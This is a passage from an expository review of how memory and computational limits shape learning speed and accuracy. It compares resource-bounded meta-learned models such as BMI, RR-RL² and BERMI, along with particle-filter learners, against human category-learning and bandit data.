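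To tell whether an odd number of lamps are on, the learner must avoid counting a lamp twice. Marking which of the 16 lamps it has seen and keeping a running tally takes 17 bits, and the learner again needs 54 looks. With 5 bits, it can wait for lamp 1, then for lamp 2, and so on, which takes 256 looks. In general, the number of looks multiplied by the bits of memory must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. Garg and colleagues proved that the same holds for checking whether two lists are identical. The same memory limit can therefore slow a learner on one question about the lamps but not on another.

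The effect of a memory limit can also depend on how exact the answer has to be. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, consider a search for a small target in a space of many dimensions, where each wrong guess brings a hint about which side the target lies on. If a rough answer will do, a searcher that remembers only a few positions does as well as one with unlimited memory. When the answer has to be very precise, they proved, a searcher with little memory needs a number of guesses that grows exponentially with a power of the number of dimensions. Category learning is a different task, but the result suggests that lenient measures of learning could hide a memory limit that a stricter criterion would expose.

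With enough data, a simple count can also replace detailed memory. Garg, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures*, analyse problems like the following. People answer a thousand yes/no questions at random, but there may be a hidden group, 2 per cent of them, who all say yes to the same twenty questions. Finding out whether the group exists from few respondents requires storing a lot about who answered what. With several times 6,250 respondents, it's enough to count the total number of yeses, because the group's extra yeses then stand out from chance variation.

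### A limit that lowers the ceiling

All the learners so far get to the right answer if they wait long enough. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found a case in which waiting doesn't help. Their learner has to decide which of two sources is producing a stream of random observations. Its whole memory is a fixed number of states, m. After each observation it moves between states by a rule that never changes, though the rule may involve chance, and its current state determines its answer. If the two sources are equally likely at the start, the lowest error rate it can approach in the long run is

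$$P^{*}=\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}$$

Here γ measures how informative a single observation can be. It is the largest ratio of an observation's probability under one source to its probability under the other, divided by the smallest such ratio.

A learner might have to decide whether a coin lands heads 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first kind of coin as with the second, and tails is two-thirds as likely, so γ, the ratio of these two numbers, is 2.25. With two memory states, the best long-run error is 40 per cent, the same as trusting the last flip. With three states it is 30.8 per cent, and with five it is 16.5 per cent. A learner that counts all the flips gets below the three-state error after 7 flips and below the five-state error after 23, and its error keeps falling towards zero.

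The machine that approaches the limit is a counter that moves up on heads, down on tails, and stops at the ends. An ordinary five-state counter that guesses when it is in the middle is wrong 27.5 per cent of the time. Hellman and Cover improved on this by making the counter usually stay at an end when a flip would move it back toward the middle. It then spends nearly all its time in the two end states, where the evidence is strongest.

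Sticky end states slow the counter down. Suppose the five-state counter starts in the middle and leaves an end state on only one in a hundred contrary flips. It reaches an end within a few flips, but 31 per cent of the time it's the wrong one, and getting from there to the right end takes about 400 flips on average. Bringing the counter's error rate closer to 16.5 per cent requires stickier ends, which slow it further. So a learner that makes the best use of a few states is limited in accuracy and slow to reach that limit.

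This result does not apply to most of the experiments that compared people with ERMI, for two reasons. The first is that it holds only when the evidence is unreliable. If one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails, γ is infinite and two states are enough for perfect answers. The labels in Shepard's problems were always right, so any limit on accuracy there would have to come from something else, such as forgetting.

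Second, the ceiling applies only if the learner uses the same rule at every step. Berg and colleagues note that if the rule can change between steps, three memory states are enough to bring the error as close to zero as desired. They exclude that case because counting steps takes extra memory, but a person in a laboratory has some idea of how long the session has lasted.

The ceiling also rises quickly as the number of states grows. Thirteen states, which is less than four bits, bring the best error in the coin problem below 1 per cent. People surely have more than four bits to spare for one coin, but they may not have four bits for each of fifty items they have to track at once. A ceiling of this kind would be most likely to appear in tasks like that. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) showed that the best error still shrinks exponentially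 with the number of states when an adversary picks the coin for each flip from one of two sets, after watching what the learner has done so far. The error shrinks at the rate for the hardest pair of coins.

### When a simpler learner is faster

A limit can also speed up learning. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of heads for the 60 per cent coin. One reports the share of heads so far. The other always answers 50 per cent, so its squared error is always 0.01. The first forecaster's estimate is right on average but varies with the flips, and its mean squared error after n flips is 0.24/n. After five flips that is 0.048, nearly five times the error of the forecaster who ignores the data. The two errors are equal after 24 flips.

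Statisticians call the second forecaster's constant error bias and the first one's swings variance. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues summarise an argument that Gigerenzer and Brighton based on this distinction in 2009. When observations are few or noisy, variance causes most of the error, and a simple strategy with little to estimate can predict better than a more flexible one. One such strategy, take-the-best, chooses between two options using only the most reliable feature on which they differ. In a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems, it did as well on average as logistic regression. That comparison tested the methods partly on the data used to fit them. When later researchers tested only on new cases, take-the-best did better than its competitors.

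Hogarth and Karelaia worked out that simple strategies do well when there are few observations compared with the number of features. Among these strategies, take-the-best suits problems in which some features are much more reliable than others, while counting all features equally suits problems in which they are similarly reliable.

No limited learner can beat a Bayes-optimal one on average, but a simple strategy can beat a flexible learner that starts with too few expectations. In 2018, Parpart and colleagues derived such strategies from Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. This account would fit the finding that people do better than ERMI on Shepard's first two problems if people come to the laboratory expecting short rules and ERMI's training left it with weaker expectations of that kind. In that case, a restriction that favours simple rules should make ERMI faster on those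 problems, so on Type 1, at least, it would not bring ERMI closer to people's slow start.

### What each limit predicts

These results concern memory, and most of them allow unlimited computation between examples. Liu (2026) studied limits on thinking time in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* and proved, under a standard conjecture about computation, that no fast method makes the Bayes-optimal choice in every case, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even if only two signals are possible. Approximating by random sampling works well when there are few possible signals, as with the sixteen rockets. Liu's decision maker acts after a single signal, so the result does not show how many examples a learner with little time to think would need.

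The table sorts the limits by their effect on the learning rate and on the ceiling.

| Limit | Examples needed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers one rule at a time | More, increasingly so with more features | Perfect, if one such rule is right |
| Too little memory for a rule on very many features | Exponentially more | Perfect after a very long wait |
| A few memory states and unreliable evidence | More, if it uses the states well | Capped |
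| Can only represent simple rules | Often fewer | Capped when the truth is not simple |
| Little memory, but the question needs only a simple record | No more | Unaffected |

Human learning curves on Shepard's problems rule out some of these as complete explanations. A learner confined to single-feature rules could never get more than six of the eight figures right on Types 3, 4 and 5, or more than half on Types 2 and 6, and people do much better than that. People also kept improving to the end on most types, which suggests slow learning more than a low limit on accuracy. A small working memory for rules or items remains a possible explanation, but on Type 1 even a learner that could remember only one rule learned faster than people. To match people, a model would have to combine a small memory with something else, perhaps a wider range of rules to search or a tendency to overlook features.

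## Meta-learned models with limited capacity

A theorem about limited memory gives the best performance possible for any learner with that limit, but it doesn't predict how a particular learner will do on a task people have tried. To study a particular learner, researchers can train a network on many problems, as with ERMI, but penalise it for complexity. Training then favours learning methods that perform well for their complexity. Binz and colleagues did this with bounded meta-learned inference (BMI).

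### How the penalty works

BMI chooses between two options, such as two films, each described by several features, and receives the correct answer after each choice. Its network is recurrent, so it reads the trials one at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas ERMI can look back at every earlier trial. BMI uses this summary to estimate how much each feature matters, then uses those estimates to predict which of the next two options is better.

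Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\;\mathbb{E}_{q(\Theta)}\left[\sum_{t}-\log p\left(c_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},\lambda_t,\Theta\right)\right]\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\,\right]$$

The part before the plus sign is the prediction loss, the same kind of objective as ERMI's with the sign reversed. The network computes its probability for the correct answer, c, from x, the difference between the two options' features, and λ, its current estimates of how much the features matter.

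The other part is the penalty. In an ordinary network, training gives each connection a single value. In BMI, training gives the connections, Θ, a range of plausible values, q, and the network has to predict well with values drawn at random from that range. The prior, p, is a reference range chosen before training. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which grows as training moves the connections away from the prior or narrows their range.

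If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a connection whose weight has to be 1, give or take 0.1, adds 3.3 bits to the divergence. Narrowing the range to 0.01 either way raises this to 6.6 bits. A connection whose weight can vary as widely as the prior allows adds nothing. BMI's actual prior favours weights of zero, so a heavy penalty removes most connections.

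Information theorists treat this divergence as a description length because it equals the number of bits needed to send the network to someone else, minus the bits that also carry a second message. The sender has to pick exact values from the range at random, and those random picks can encode the second message.

The parameter β sets how much each unit of description length must reduce the prediction loss to be kept. With β = 0, description length is not penalized, and the network comes close to an ideal Bayesian learner. With β = 0.01, the value in the group's simulations, a hundred units of description length must reduce the prediction loss by at least one unit per task. As β grows, the network keeps fewer connections and its strategies get simpler. If β is large enough, the best network stores nothing and guesses.

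BMI penalises the learning procedure, not the memory of particular trials. Binz and colleagues state that it does not penalise storing the options' features. A heavily penalised network may still lose track of earlier trials, because preserving them takes well-tuned connections, but the objective does not directly penalise remembering them. So BMI is a poor model of someone who has a good method but can't remember earlier trials.

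Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd raised a more general objection in 1999. They argued that working out the best use of limited resources can take more computation than solving the original problem, so a limited mind could hardly do it. Binz and colleagues reply, much as Lieder and Griffiths do, that the optimising happens beforehand, in BMI's case during meta-learning. Participants in the Binz experiments improved within tasks but not from one task to the next, which fits the idea that they already had their method when they arrived. But the experiments lasted about half an hour, so slower improvement wouldn't have shown up.

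### Three experiments with aliens

In the experiments, students at the University of Marburg predicted which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each alien had a number for each of several attributes. The attributes had no meaning outside the experiment, so the students had to learn from feedback how much each one mattered. Each student did 30 tasks of ten trials, and the importance of the attributes changed from task to task.

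The group first trained BMI on three versions of the problem with four attributes. In one version the network received the attributes in order of importance. In another, higher numbers always made winning more likely. In the last it had neither kind of information. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the resulting strategies weighted the attributes. With four attributes it is 0 if all of them get equal weight and 0.75 if only one counts.

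When BMI was given the order of the attributes' importance, it relied almost entirely on the most important one. When it was given the direction of each attribute's effect, it weighted all the attributes about equally. With neither piece of information, it weighted the attributes differently and didn't settle on either simple strategy. Psychologists had proposed both simple strategies long before, but nobody had programmed them into BMI.

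| What the students knew | Attributes | Students | Correct answers | Strategy that fitted most students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of importance | 4 | 28 | 68.3% | One attribute (23 students) |
| Higher numbers help | 4 | 24 | 73.9% | Equal weights (all 24) |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 71.6% | Weighted combination, as in BMI (22) |

The students' strategies changed with the information they had, as BMI predicted. This is good evidence for BMI as a theory of which strategy people choose, partly because earlier studies had found little sign of such simple strategies when people were shown all the information.

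The last row of the table leaves out an earlier version of the experiment, which used four attributes. Binz and colleagues switched to two after a substantial number of students performed at or near chance on the four-attribute version, where an ideal learner would be right 85 per cent of the time by the tenth trial. A small memory should hurt more as the number of attributes grows, so the students' poor performance is consistent with a memory limit, but it could also mean that some of them gave up.

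### Simpler or slower?

The penalty affects how fast BMI's strategy changes with experience. When both networks had the attributes in order of importance, the same network without the penalty first relied mainly on the top attribute, then combined several attributes in more and more of its decisions as evidence accumulated. BMI kept using one attribute. The students did too, since the one-attribute strategy described their answers better than a weighted combination on each of the ten trials.

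So in this experiment the limit kept the learner at the first stage instead of slowing its progress through the same stages. A learner that uses one attribute probably reaches its final accuracy sooner than one that uses all four, but that accuracy is lower.

People in the rocket experiment moved from using single features to using several. A penalty that keeps a network simple permanently would explain why they started with single features but not why they later used several. Ten trials may also be too few to show a change that takes people a hundred, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that a longer learning phase might have shown learning effects that theirs could not.

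They did check the fitted limit against something other than the choices. In all three experiments, students whose answers called for a larger β also responded faster. If we take two students at random, the one with the larger β was the faster in roughly 70 per cent of pairs. (The paper prints the correlation for the third experiment without its minus sign, but the test statistic beside it is negative.)

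This is better evidence than a good fit alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, a student who wasn't trying would also answer quickly and use a simple strategy. Second, β limits storage, while response time measures how long the procedure takes to run. A network with fewer connections has fewer sums to do, so the two are plausibly linked, but that link is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theory.

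After each task in the third experiment, the students also said which attribute was more important and whether high numbers helped. BMI predicted their answers about whether high numbers helped far better than the ideal learner did, and it was no better at predicting which attribute they said was more important. These results support BMI over the ideal learner, but they don't measure anyone's capacity.

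A later result makes it less clear how much of the pattern comes from limited capacity. Jagadish and colleagues trained ERMI, which has no capacity limit, on decision tasks written by a language model, and reported the same three strategies. ERMI was also the best model for the most students in the third experiment, an estimated 73 per cent with two attributes and 63 per cent with four. Its competitors included an unlimited network trained on hand-made tasks but not BMI, so nobody has yet published a study that directly compares realistic tasks and limited capacity as explanations of these data.

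The claim that ERMI uses the same strategies also needs some qualification. When ERMI was given the attributes' order of importance, its Gini coefficient on the tenth trial averaged 0.34. Weights in the proportion 6:3:2:1 have a coefficient of 0.33, and a learner with those weights still uses every attribute. BMI's coefficient was close to the maximum. Limited capacity therefore seems to produce simple strategies that realistic training tasks don't, and the students' answers in that experiment looked more like BMI's.

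### Slot machines

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same penalty to learning in two-armed bandit problems. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to balance trying the less familiar machine against playing the one that has paid better so far.

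Their model is called RR-RL². Earlier researchers had used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, to train a network that could then learn new bandit problems by itself, and they called this RL². Binz and Schulz added a cap on the description length:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\,\right]\le C$$

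Here r is the reward on each choice, H is the number of choices, W is the network's connections, and C is the cap on total bits. BMI penalizes each bit instead of capping the total, but the difference is small in practice because RR-RL² training adjusts a per-bit penalty until the network meets the cap.

They trained networks with caps from 1 to 10,000 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so 100 nats is about 18 characters of plain text, and 10,000 nats is just under two kilobytes. The network has roughly 50,000 connections, so under the smaller caps hardly any can have a precise value.

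The human data came from a 2018 study by Samuel Gershman, in which 44 people each played 20 bandit problems of ten choices. Binz and Schulz described both the people and the networks with a formula from that study, in which the probability of choosing the first machine is

$$\Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

V is how much better the first machine looks so far, RU is how much more uncertain its payout is than the other machine's, and TU is the total uncertainty about both. Φ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 50 per cent. Each w measures how much a player relies on one of three strategies.

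A player who uses only w₁ picks the better-looking machine more often the larger its apparent advantage, and uncertainty does not affect how randomly they choose. This resembles Boltzmann exploration. Adding w₂ gives a bonus to the machine the player knows less about. A player who uses only w₃ chooses more randomly when total uncertainty is higher, which is equivalent to Thompson sampling in this task. If the first machine looks 2 points better and w₃ is 1, the player chooses it 69 per cent of the time when total uncertainty is 4, and 98 per cent of the time when it is 1.

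| Description length | How the network explores |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | Boltzmann-like and very noisy |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | Increasingly by Thompson sampling, with a little Boltzmann exploration |
| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | Mostly by Thompson sampling, with a small bonus for the uncertain machine |

The average coefficient in the first row was only 0.15. With that value for w₁, a machine that looks 2 points better is chosen 62 per cent of the time.

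Binz and Schulz compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower when a model fits closely and has fewer adjustable numbers. RR-RL² scored 5,563 and the formula with all three w's scored 6,159. RR-RL² also described 32 of the 44 people best, and it beat the unlimited network.

RR-RL²'s improvement over the formula is real and consistent across people, but small on any single choice. The 596-point gap covers 8,800 choices. RR-RL² has two adjustable numbers per person, the cap and a rate of random slips, and the formula has three. If the scores are sums over the 44 people, the extra number accounts for about 233 of the 596 points. The remaining points mean that RR-RL² typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.75, compared with about 0.73 for the formula.

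The BIC also counts the cap as a single parameter, although the cap selects among thousands of separately trained networks that use different kinds of strategies. The model is therefore more flexible than its parameter count suggests. Its success is still informative, because a single scale from simple to complex captured differences between people that would otherwise need several parameters.

Regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the better machine, fell as the description length grew. But regret over ten choices doesn't show whether a player learned slowly at first or still chose poorly at the end. The problems also require little learning, because the machines' average payouts varied several times as much as the payouts of any one machine. Trying each machine once would reveal the better one about nine times out of ten, so the player's main difficulty is deciding when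 to explore.

The networks with the smallest caps behaved erratically, but a person can also seem erratic by pressing the wrong button despite knowing the right answer. The fitted rate of random slips is meant to account for such errors, though with ten choices per problem they can be hard to distinguish from the effects of limited capacity.

Binz and Schulz had no separate measure of capacity for the 44 people. They compared the effects of changing the description length with those of brain injury and growing up, which tests the general idea but not the caps fitted to individual people. They also list limits that the cap leaves out, such as limited computation time and the small number of items that people can hold in short-term memory. Both seem closer to the limits a person faces when sorting rockets.

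### Very small networks

A simpler way to limit a network is to make it small, as Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues did in *A theory of learning to infer* (2020). According to Binz and colleagues, Dasgupta's team taught networks to approximate Bayesian inference from information about a problem's prior and evidence. By restricting the networks' size, the team accounted for many human errors, including conservatism, Edwards's name for revising beliefs too little.

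A small calculation shows how a size limit could do this. In the poker-chip problem, each extra red chip should add 0.85 to the logarithm of the odds if the bags are 70 and 30 per cent red, but only 0.20 if they are 55 and 45 per cent red. Suppose a network that meets both kinds of bag equally often is too small to use a different number for each, and settles halfway, at 0.52. After four more reds than blues, it would give a probability of 89 per cent for the mostly red bag in both cases, when the right answers are 97 and 69 per cent.

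This network under-reacts to the strong evidence, treating four extra chips as if they were about two and a half, and over-reacts to the weak evidence. So a limit on size can make a learner react too little or too much, depending on how the current problem compares with the problems it was trained on. Anyone who attributes slow learning to such a limit therefore has to specify the training problems.

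The chip problem presents all the evidence at once, so it measures how much people revise their beliefs in response to a given amount of evidence, not how they improve with practice. People would learn slowly if they under-reacted in the same way to feedback on each trial, but the chip problem doesn't test whether they do.

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar used even smaller recurrent networks, with one to four units, in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). They trained each network to predict the choices of one animal or person in reward-learning tasks, and the networks often did this better than standard models of learning.

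BMI and RR-RL² learn to do the task well within a capacity limit, and researchers then compare their behaviour with people's. Ji-An and colleagues instead trained tiny networks to imitate people's choices directly, so the networks' size shows how much information about the past is needed to predict behaviour well. If two numbers carried from trial to trial are enough to predict someone's choices, the person may have little capacity, or may have plenty and use a simple strategy in a simple task. Even optimal play on a two-armed bandit requires tracking only a few numbers, mainly each machine's average payout so far and how often it has been tried.

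### BERMI

None of these models learned the categories that ERMI learned faster than people did. *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2025) provides the direct test with BERMI, a model with limited computational capacity trained on realistic tasks generated by a language model. The paper reports that BERMI explained human choices better than eight other models in two category-learning experiments, and that it captured the difficulty of different problems and the speed of learning "much better than other competing models".

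If that holds up, it is the strongest result so far for the explanation from limited computation, because it tests the remedy the group had suggested for ERMI's speed. But the conference proceedings contain only a one-paragraph abstract, without learning curves or figures, and the size of the improvement is unpublished. The abstract also doesn't specify the kind of limit, although the group's 2024 paper on ERMI cited BMI as an example of how to add one.

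Jagadish's October 2024 CV listed a paper on BERMI as in preparation, covering function learning and decisions as well as categories. A later web page of his doesn't include a BERMI paper among its key publications.

A penalty on description length may not slow ERMI in the right way. Suppose a network uses the exemplar strategy to classify Smith and Minda's exception word 111101, which belongs with the words that resemble 000000. If each mismatching letter cuts the similarity to a fifth, the network gives the right category a probability of 72 per cent after one full block. If the penalty makes the network less sensitive to mismatches, so that each one only halves the similarity, the probability is 42 per cent.

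Further practice doesn't help the blunter network. Every later block repeats the same fourteen words, which multiplies both totals by the same amount, so the probability is still 42 per cent after ten blocks. To match people, who eventually learn the exceptions, the network would have to make sharper comparisons as its record of trials grows, and the limit would have to delay this sharpening without preventing it. A real transformer is more flexible than this calculation assumes, and training on noisy tasks might well teach it to wait for repetition. But a limit that only blunts the comparisons would keep the network's performance on the exceptions low, whereas people's performance slowly improves.

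A fuller account of BERMI would also explain how the group set the limit. If they chose it to fit the same people's answers, some of the closer match to human learning speed would be automatic, since fitting a slow learner's answers will select a slow network. The improvement still wouldn't be trivial, because ERMI learned too fast even though its decision noise was also adjustable. To show that the limit is a property of the person, the group could fit it to each person's answers on Shepard's problems and use the same value to predict how many trials that person needs to learn the exceptions among Smith and Minda's words.

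## Models of learners with few samples, little memory or narrow attention

BMI limits how complicated a learning method can be. Other researchers keep the ideal method, Bayes' rule, but limit how much of the calculation the learner does on each trial. Such a learner might consider only a few hypotheses, forget most of the evidence or look at one feature at a time.

### The particle filter

Revising the probability of every hypothesis after each example quickly becomes impractical, since even nine rockets can be grouped into clusters in 21,147 ways. A particle filter, a method from statistics, replaces the full list with a limited number of guesses called particles. Each particle is one complete hypothesis, and more probable hypotheses have more particles.

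In an experiment in Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, red blocks set off a machine five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Participants then saw a white block that had lost its coloured cover and guessed the cover's colour. Before they saw the white block on the machine, 50 per cent of the preschool children guessed red, 20 per cent green and 30 per cent blue.

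A filter with 100 particles could start from the same proportions. Suppose the machine stays off when the white block goes on it.

1. The filter weights each particle by the probability of that result under its hypothesis, which is 1/6 for red, 1/2 for green and 5/6 for blue.
2. It adds up the weights for each colour, which gives 8.3 for red, 10 for green and 25 for blue.
3. It draws 100 new particles in proportion to those totals, so it ends up with about 19 red, 23 green and 58 blue.

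Bayes' rule gives almost exactly the same percentages. The learner starts the next example from the new particles, so it doesn't have to store the old ones.

Luck matters much more with few particles. A learner who drew only three would have no red among them 53 per cent of the time. Reweighting can't restore a lost hypothesis, even if the machine then lights up ten times in a row. The order of the examples therefore matters, because early evidence can eliminate a hypothesis that later evidence would have supported.

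A learner with one particle can't learn by reweighting, because its only hypothesis always has all the weight and every new draw returns the same one. Researchers have proposed several other ways for such a learner to change its hypothesis.

### Sorting with a single particle

In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) used a model in which the hypothesis grows as the learner sees more items. John Anderson published the model in the early 1990s. Its learner groups items into clusters and treats the category label as one more feature of each item. Before the learner looks at an item's features, the chance that the item belongs to a cluster is proportional to the cluster's size, and there is a small chance that it starts a new one. With one common setting, the tenth item has a 60 per cent chance of joining a cluster of six, a 30 per cent chance of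 joining a cluster of three and a 10 per cent chance of starting its own. The learner then multiplies each chance by how well the item's features and label match the cluster.

A particle here is one way of grouping everything seen so far. A one-particle learner assigns each new item to a cluster at random, in proportion to the clusters' probabilities, and never revises earlier assignments.

Smith and Minda's exception words show how this can slow learning. Suppose the learner has seen each of the twelve ordinary words once and has put them into two clusters, one for each category. The learner then sees the exception 111101 with its label. With the settings that best fitted Smith and Minda's participants, the learner has a 56 per cent chance of putting the exception in the wrong category's cluster, because it looks like the words there. The learner has a 35 per cent chance of starting a new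 cluster for it and a 9 per cent chance of putting it in the right category's cluster.

Once the exception has its own cluster, later copies of it tend to go there too, and the learner labels it correctly. If it joins the wrong cluster, that cluster then contains a copy of it and fits later copies better. By the time the learner has seen every ordinary word twice, the chance that the exception starts its own cluster is 11 per cent. The learner still groups the exception with the words it resembles, despite having seen the correct label each time.

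Anderson's shortcut was to always choose the most probable cluster, which in this example would always be the wrong one. Sanborn and colleagues found that, with the shortcut's best settings, an exception's first cluster determined where it went in every later block. Random draws let different simulated learners move the exception to another cluster at different times, as people do. Across 80 combinations of settings, the one-particle learner always fitted Smith and Minda's data better than the shortcut did, and it fitted the exceptions better in 76.

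They also looked at the effect of order. Anderson and Michael Matessa had shown 40 people 16 items with four features each, in an order that made either the first two features or the last two stand out early. Afterwards 25 people, or 62.5 per cent, divided the items by a feature that their order had emphasised, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anderson's shortcut did this every time, the one-particle learner 63 per cent of the time and a learner with 100 particles 52 per cent of the time.

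The match between 62.5 and 63 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 40 people the margin of error runs from about 47 to 76 per cent. That range rules out Anderson's shortcut but not the learner with 100 particles.

### Group averages and individual jumps

Each person may learn Shepard's easiest problem in a single moment, even though the average error across people falls smoothly. Pigeons seem to learn that way. In 2004 Randy Gallistel and colleagues reanalysed records of pigeons learning that a signal predicted food. The average rate of pecking rose slowly and smoothly, but in the individual records pecking began abruptly, often within a single trial, and then kept fluctuating.

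In *The pigeon as particle filter*, Daw and Courville model a pigeon as a Bayesian learner with one particle, its current estimate of how much food a signal predicts. The simulated pigeon treats that estimate as certain. An exact Bayesian learner also tracks its uncertainty, so it can make large changes to its estimate at the start, when it knows little.

This difference has a large effect on learning speed. With Daw and Courville's settings, the learner that ignores its own uncertainty closes about 4 per cent of the remaining gap on an average trial and needs 18 trials to get halfway. An exact learner whose initial uncertainty is about the size of the reward closes 80 per cent of the gap on the first trial. Overconfidence can therefore make a learner slow even if it forgets nothing.

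This learner is slow, but it learns too smoothly to resemble a pigeon. Daw and Courville therefore had it assume that the world has a 7.5 per cent chance of changing on each trial. If food arrives when the learner expects none, it may conclude that the world has changed and adopt a new estimate close to what it has just seen. On an early trial this happens about 15 per cent of the time, and the new estimate is on average 80 per cent of the way to the right value. Each simulated pigeon then learns mostly in one step, at an unpredictable moment, but the average over many pigeons is smooth.

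Average learning curves alone can't distinguish gradual learners from sudden ones. If everybody in one group closes 4 per cent of the remaining gap on every trial, and everybody in another has a 4 per cent chance per trial of learning the whole thing at once, the two groups have the same average curve. When the average reaches the halfway point, everybody in the gradual group is half right, while half of the sudden group know the answer and the other half know nothing.

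On Shepard's problems, the gap between people's average error and its final level halves about every 25 trials. This is consistent with each person having about a 1 in 37 chance per trial of hitting on the answer. If so, people may learn no less than ERMI from each example but take longer to think of the right idea. The pigeon results can't show whether people learn this way, and on the harder problems a person might improve in several small jumps, one for each figure that has to be memorised.

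A group can also appear to reason in a way that none of its members do. Suppose people see signals A and B together, followed by a reward, and then B alone, followed by the same reward. They usually end up expecting less from A, as if they had worked out that B accounted for the reward all along. An exact Bayesian learner lowers its estimate for A because it remembers that A and B together account for one reward. Daw and Courville's one-particle learners keep no such record, but their estimate for A also falls on average. The learners that had credited A are the most surprised when B alone brings the reward, so they are the most likely to discard their estimates and start again.

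### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

Bonawitz and colleagues proposed another one-particle learner. After each result, it keeps its hypothesis with a probability equal to that of the result under the hypothesis. Otherwise, it draws a new one from the updated Bayesian probabilities. For example, if the learner thinks the white block is red and the machine stays off, it keeps that hypothesis one time in six.

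Of 100 such learners, say 50 start with red, 20 with green and 30 with blue. After the machine stays off, about 8, 10 and 25 of them keep their colours. The other 57 draw again, and 19 per cent of them get red, 23 per cent green and 58 per cent blue. In total, 19 learners now have red, 23 green and 58 blue, which matches the exact Bayesian answer. The researchers proved that this match holds in general.

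So the group's beliefs keep up with the ideal learner's, but its answers are less accurate. An ideal learner would answer blue and be right 58 per cent of the time, whereas learners who answer with one randomly drawn hypothesis would be right 42 per cent of the time. Vul et al. (2014) describe the same pattern more widely, with people's average judgements matching the Bayesian average and individual answers spread over the possibilities in proportion to their probability.

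This learner is much less limited than the one-rule learner that psychologists used in the 1960s, which replaced a failed rule without using earlier evidence. It uses everything it has seen each time it draws again, and saves effort only by not drawing after every trial.

Bonawitz and colleagues asked people to guess after every result and compared two models. In one, people keep a hypothesis until the evidence goes against it, and in the other, they draw a new one each time. Both models predict the same group averages, so the comparison depends on how often individuals switch hypotheses.

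In one experiment, a block of one colour could light up a block of the other, and the evidence ruled out most of the 16 possible explanations. Of the 20 adults whose first guess agreed with the evidence, three switched to another explanation. If they had drawn a new explanation after seeing the evidence, 62 per cent would have been expected to switch. Among children aged four and five, two out of 15 switched, compared with a predicted 42 per cent.

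The results for the white block are less tidy. The researchers compared log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Participants | Keep until it fails | Draw afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 adults | −215 | −251 |
| 40 children, same experimenter throughout | −217 | −197 |
| 40 children, new experimenter for each guess | −172 | −200 |

The researchers suspected that the children in the middle row had taken the repeated question as a hint that they were wrong. To remove the hint, they ran the version with changing experimenters on a new group of children, who behaved like the adults. The explanation is reasonable, and it means that a small social cue can change which model of a child's memory fits best.

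Drawing from the up-to-date probabilities is still hard when there are many hypotheses. With four variables that might cause one another, there are 543 possible causal diagrams without loops, but at most 12 can be reached from any one diagram by adding, removing or reversing a single link. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues propose that people hold one causal theory and revise it gradually. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of science to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, plank by plank. On their account, people's eventual beliefs depend as much on their reluctance to give up their current theory as on the truth.

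In an earlier study, *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015), people intervened on systems of three and four variables to learn how the systems worked. They mostly succeeded, but their successive answers depended on one another, and they struggled when the systems were very noisy. A learner who changes their theory in small steps should need more evidence when the starting theory is far from the truth, because they must pass through several wrong theories, some of which may fit the evidence worse than their current one.

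### More features than a learner can attend to

In *Do additional features help or hurt category learning?*, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues tested whether people fall further behind an ideal learner as the number of features grows, as a learner that stores only one rule does. They showed 886 people drawings of amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 legs, where each leg had one of two forms. People sorted the amoebas into two made-up species in 100 trials with feedback.

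In every condition, one feature predicted the species 90 per cent of the time. In the "single" condition, the other features were useless. In the "intermediate" condition, the other features each predicted the species 70 per cent of the time. In the "all" condition, every feature predicted it 90 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this arrangement a family resemblance, because members of a category share many features but no single feature is required for membership.

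| Condition | Accuracy lost going from 4 features to 16 | Average error of ideal model | Average error of one-feature statistical model | Average error of one-rule model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 14 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Intermediate | 11 points | 25 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Single | 15 points | 25 points | 1 point | 2 points |

The ideal model does better than people in every case. It uses every feature on every trial and counts how often each one occurs with each species. The one-feature statistical model keeps the same kind of counts, but uses only one feature per trial, both to decide and to learn. The one-rule model applies a fixed rule about a single feature, such as "curly third leg means species A".

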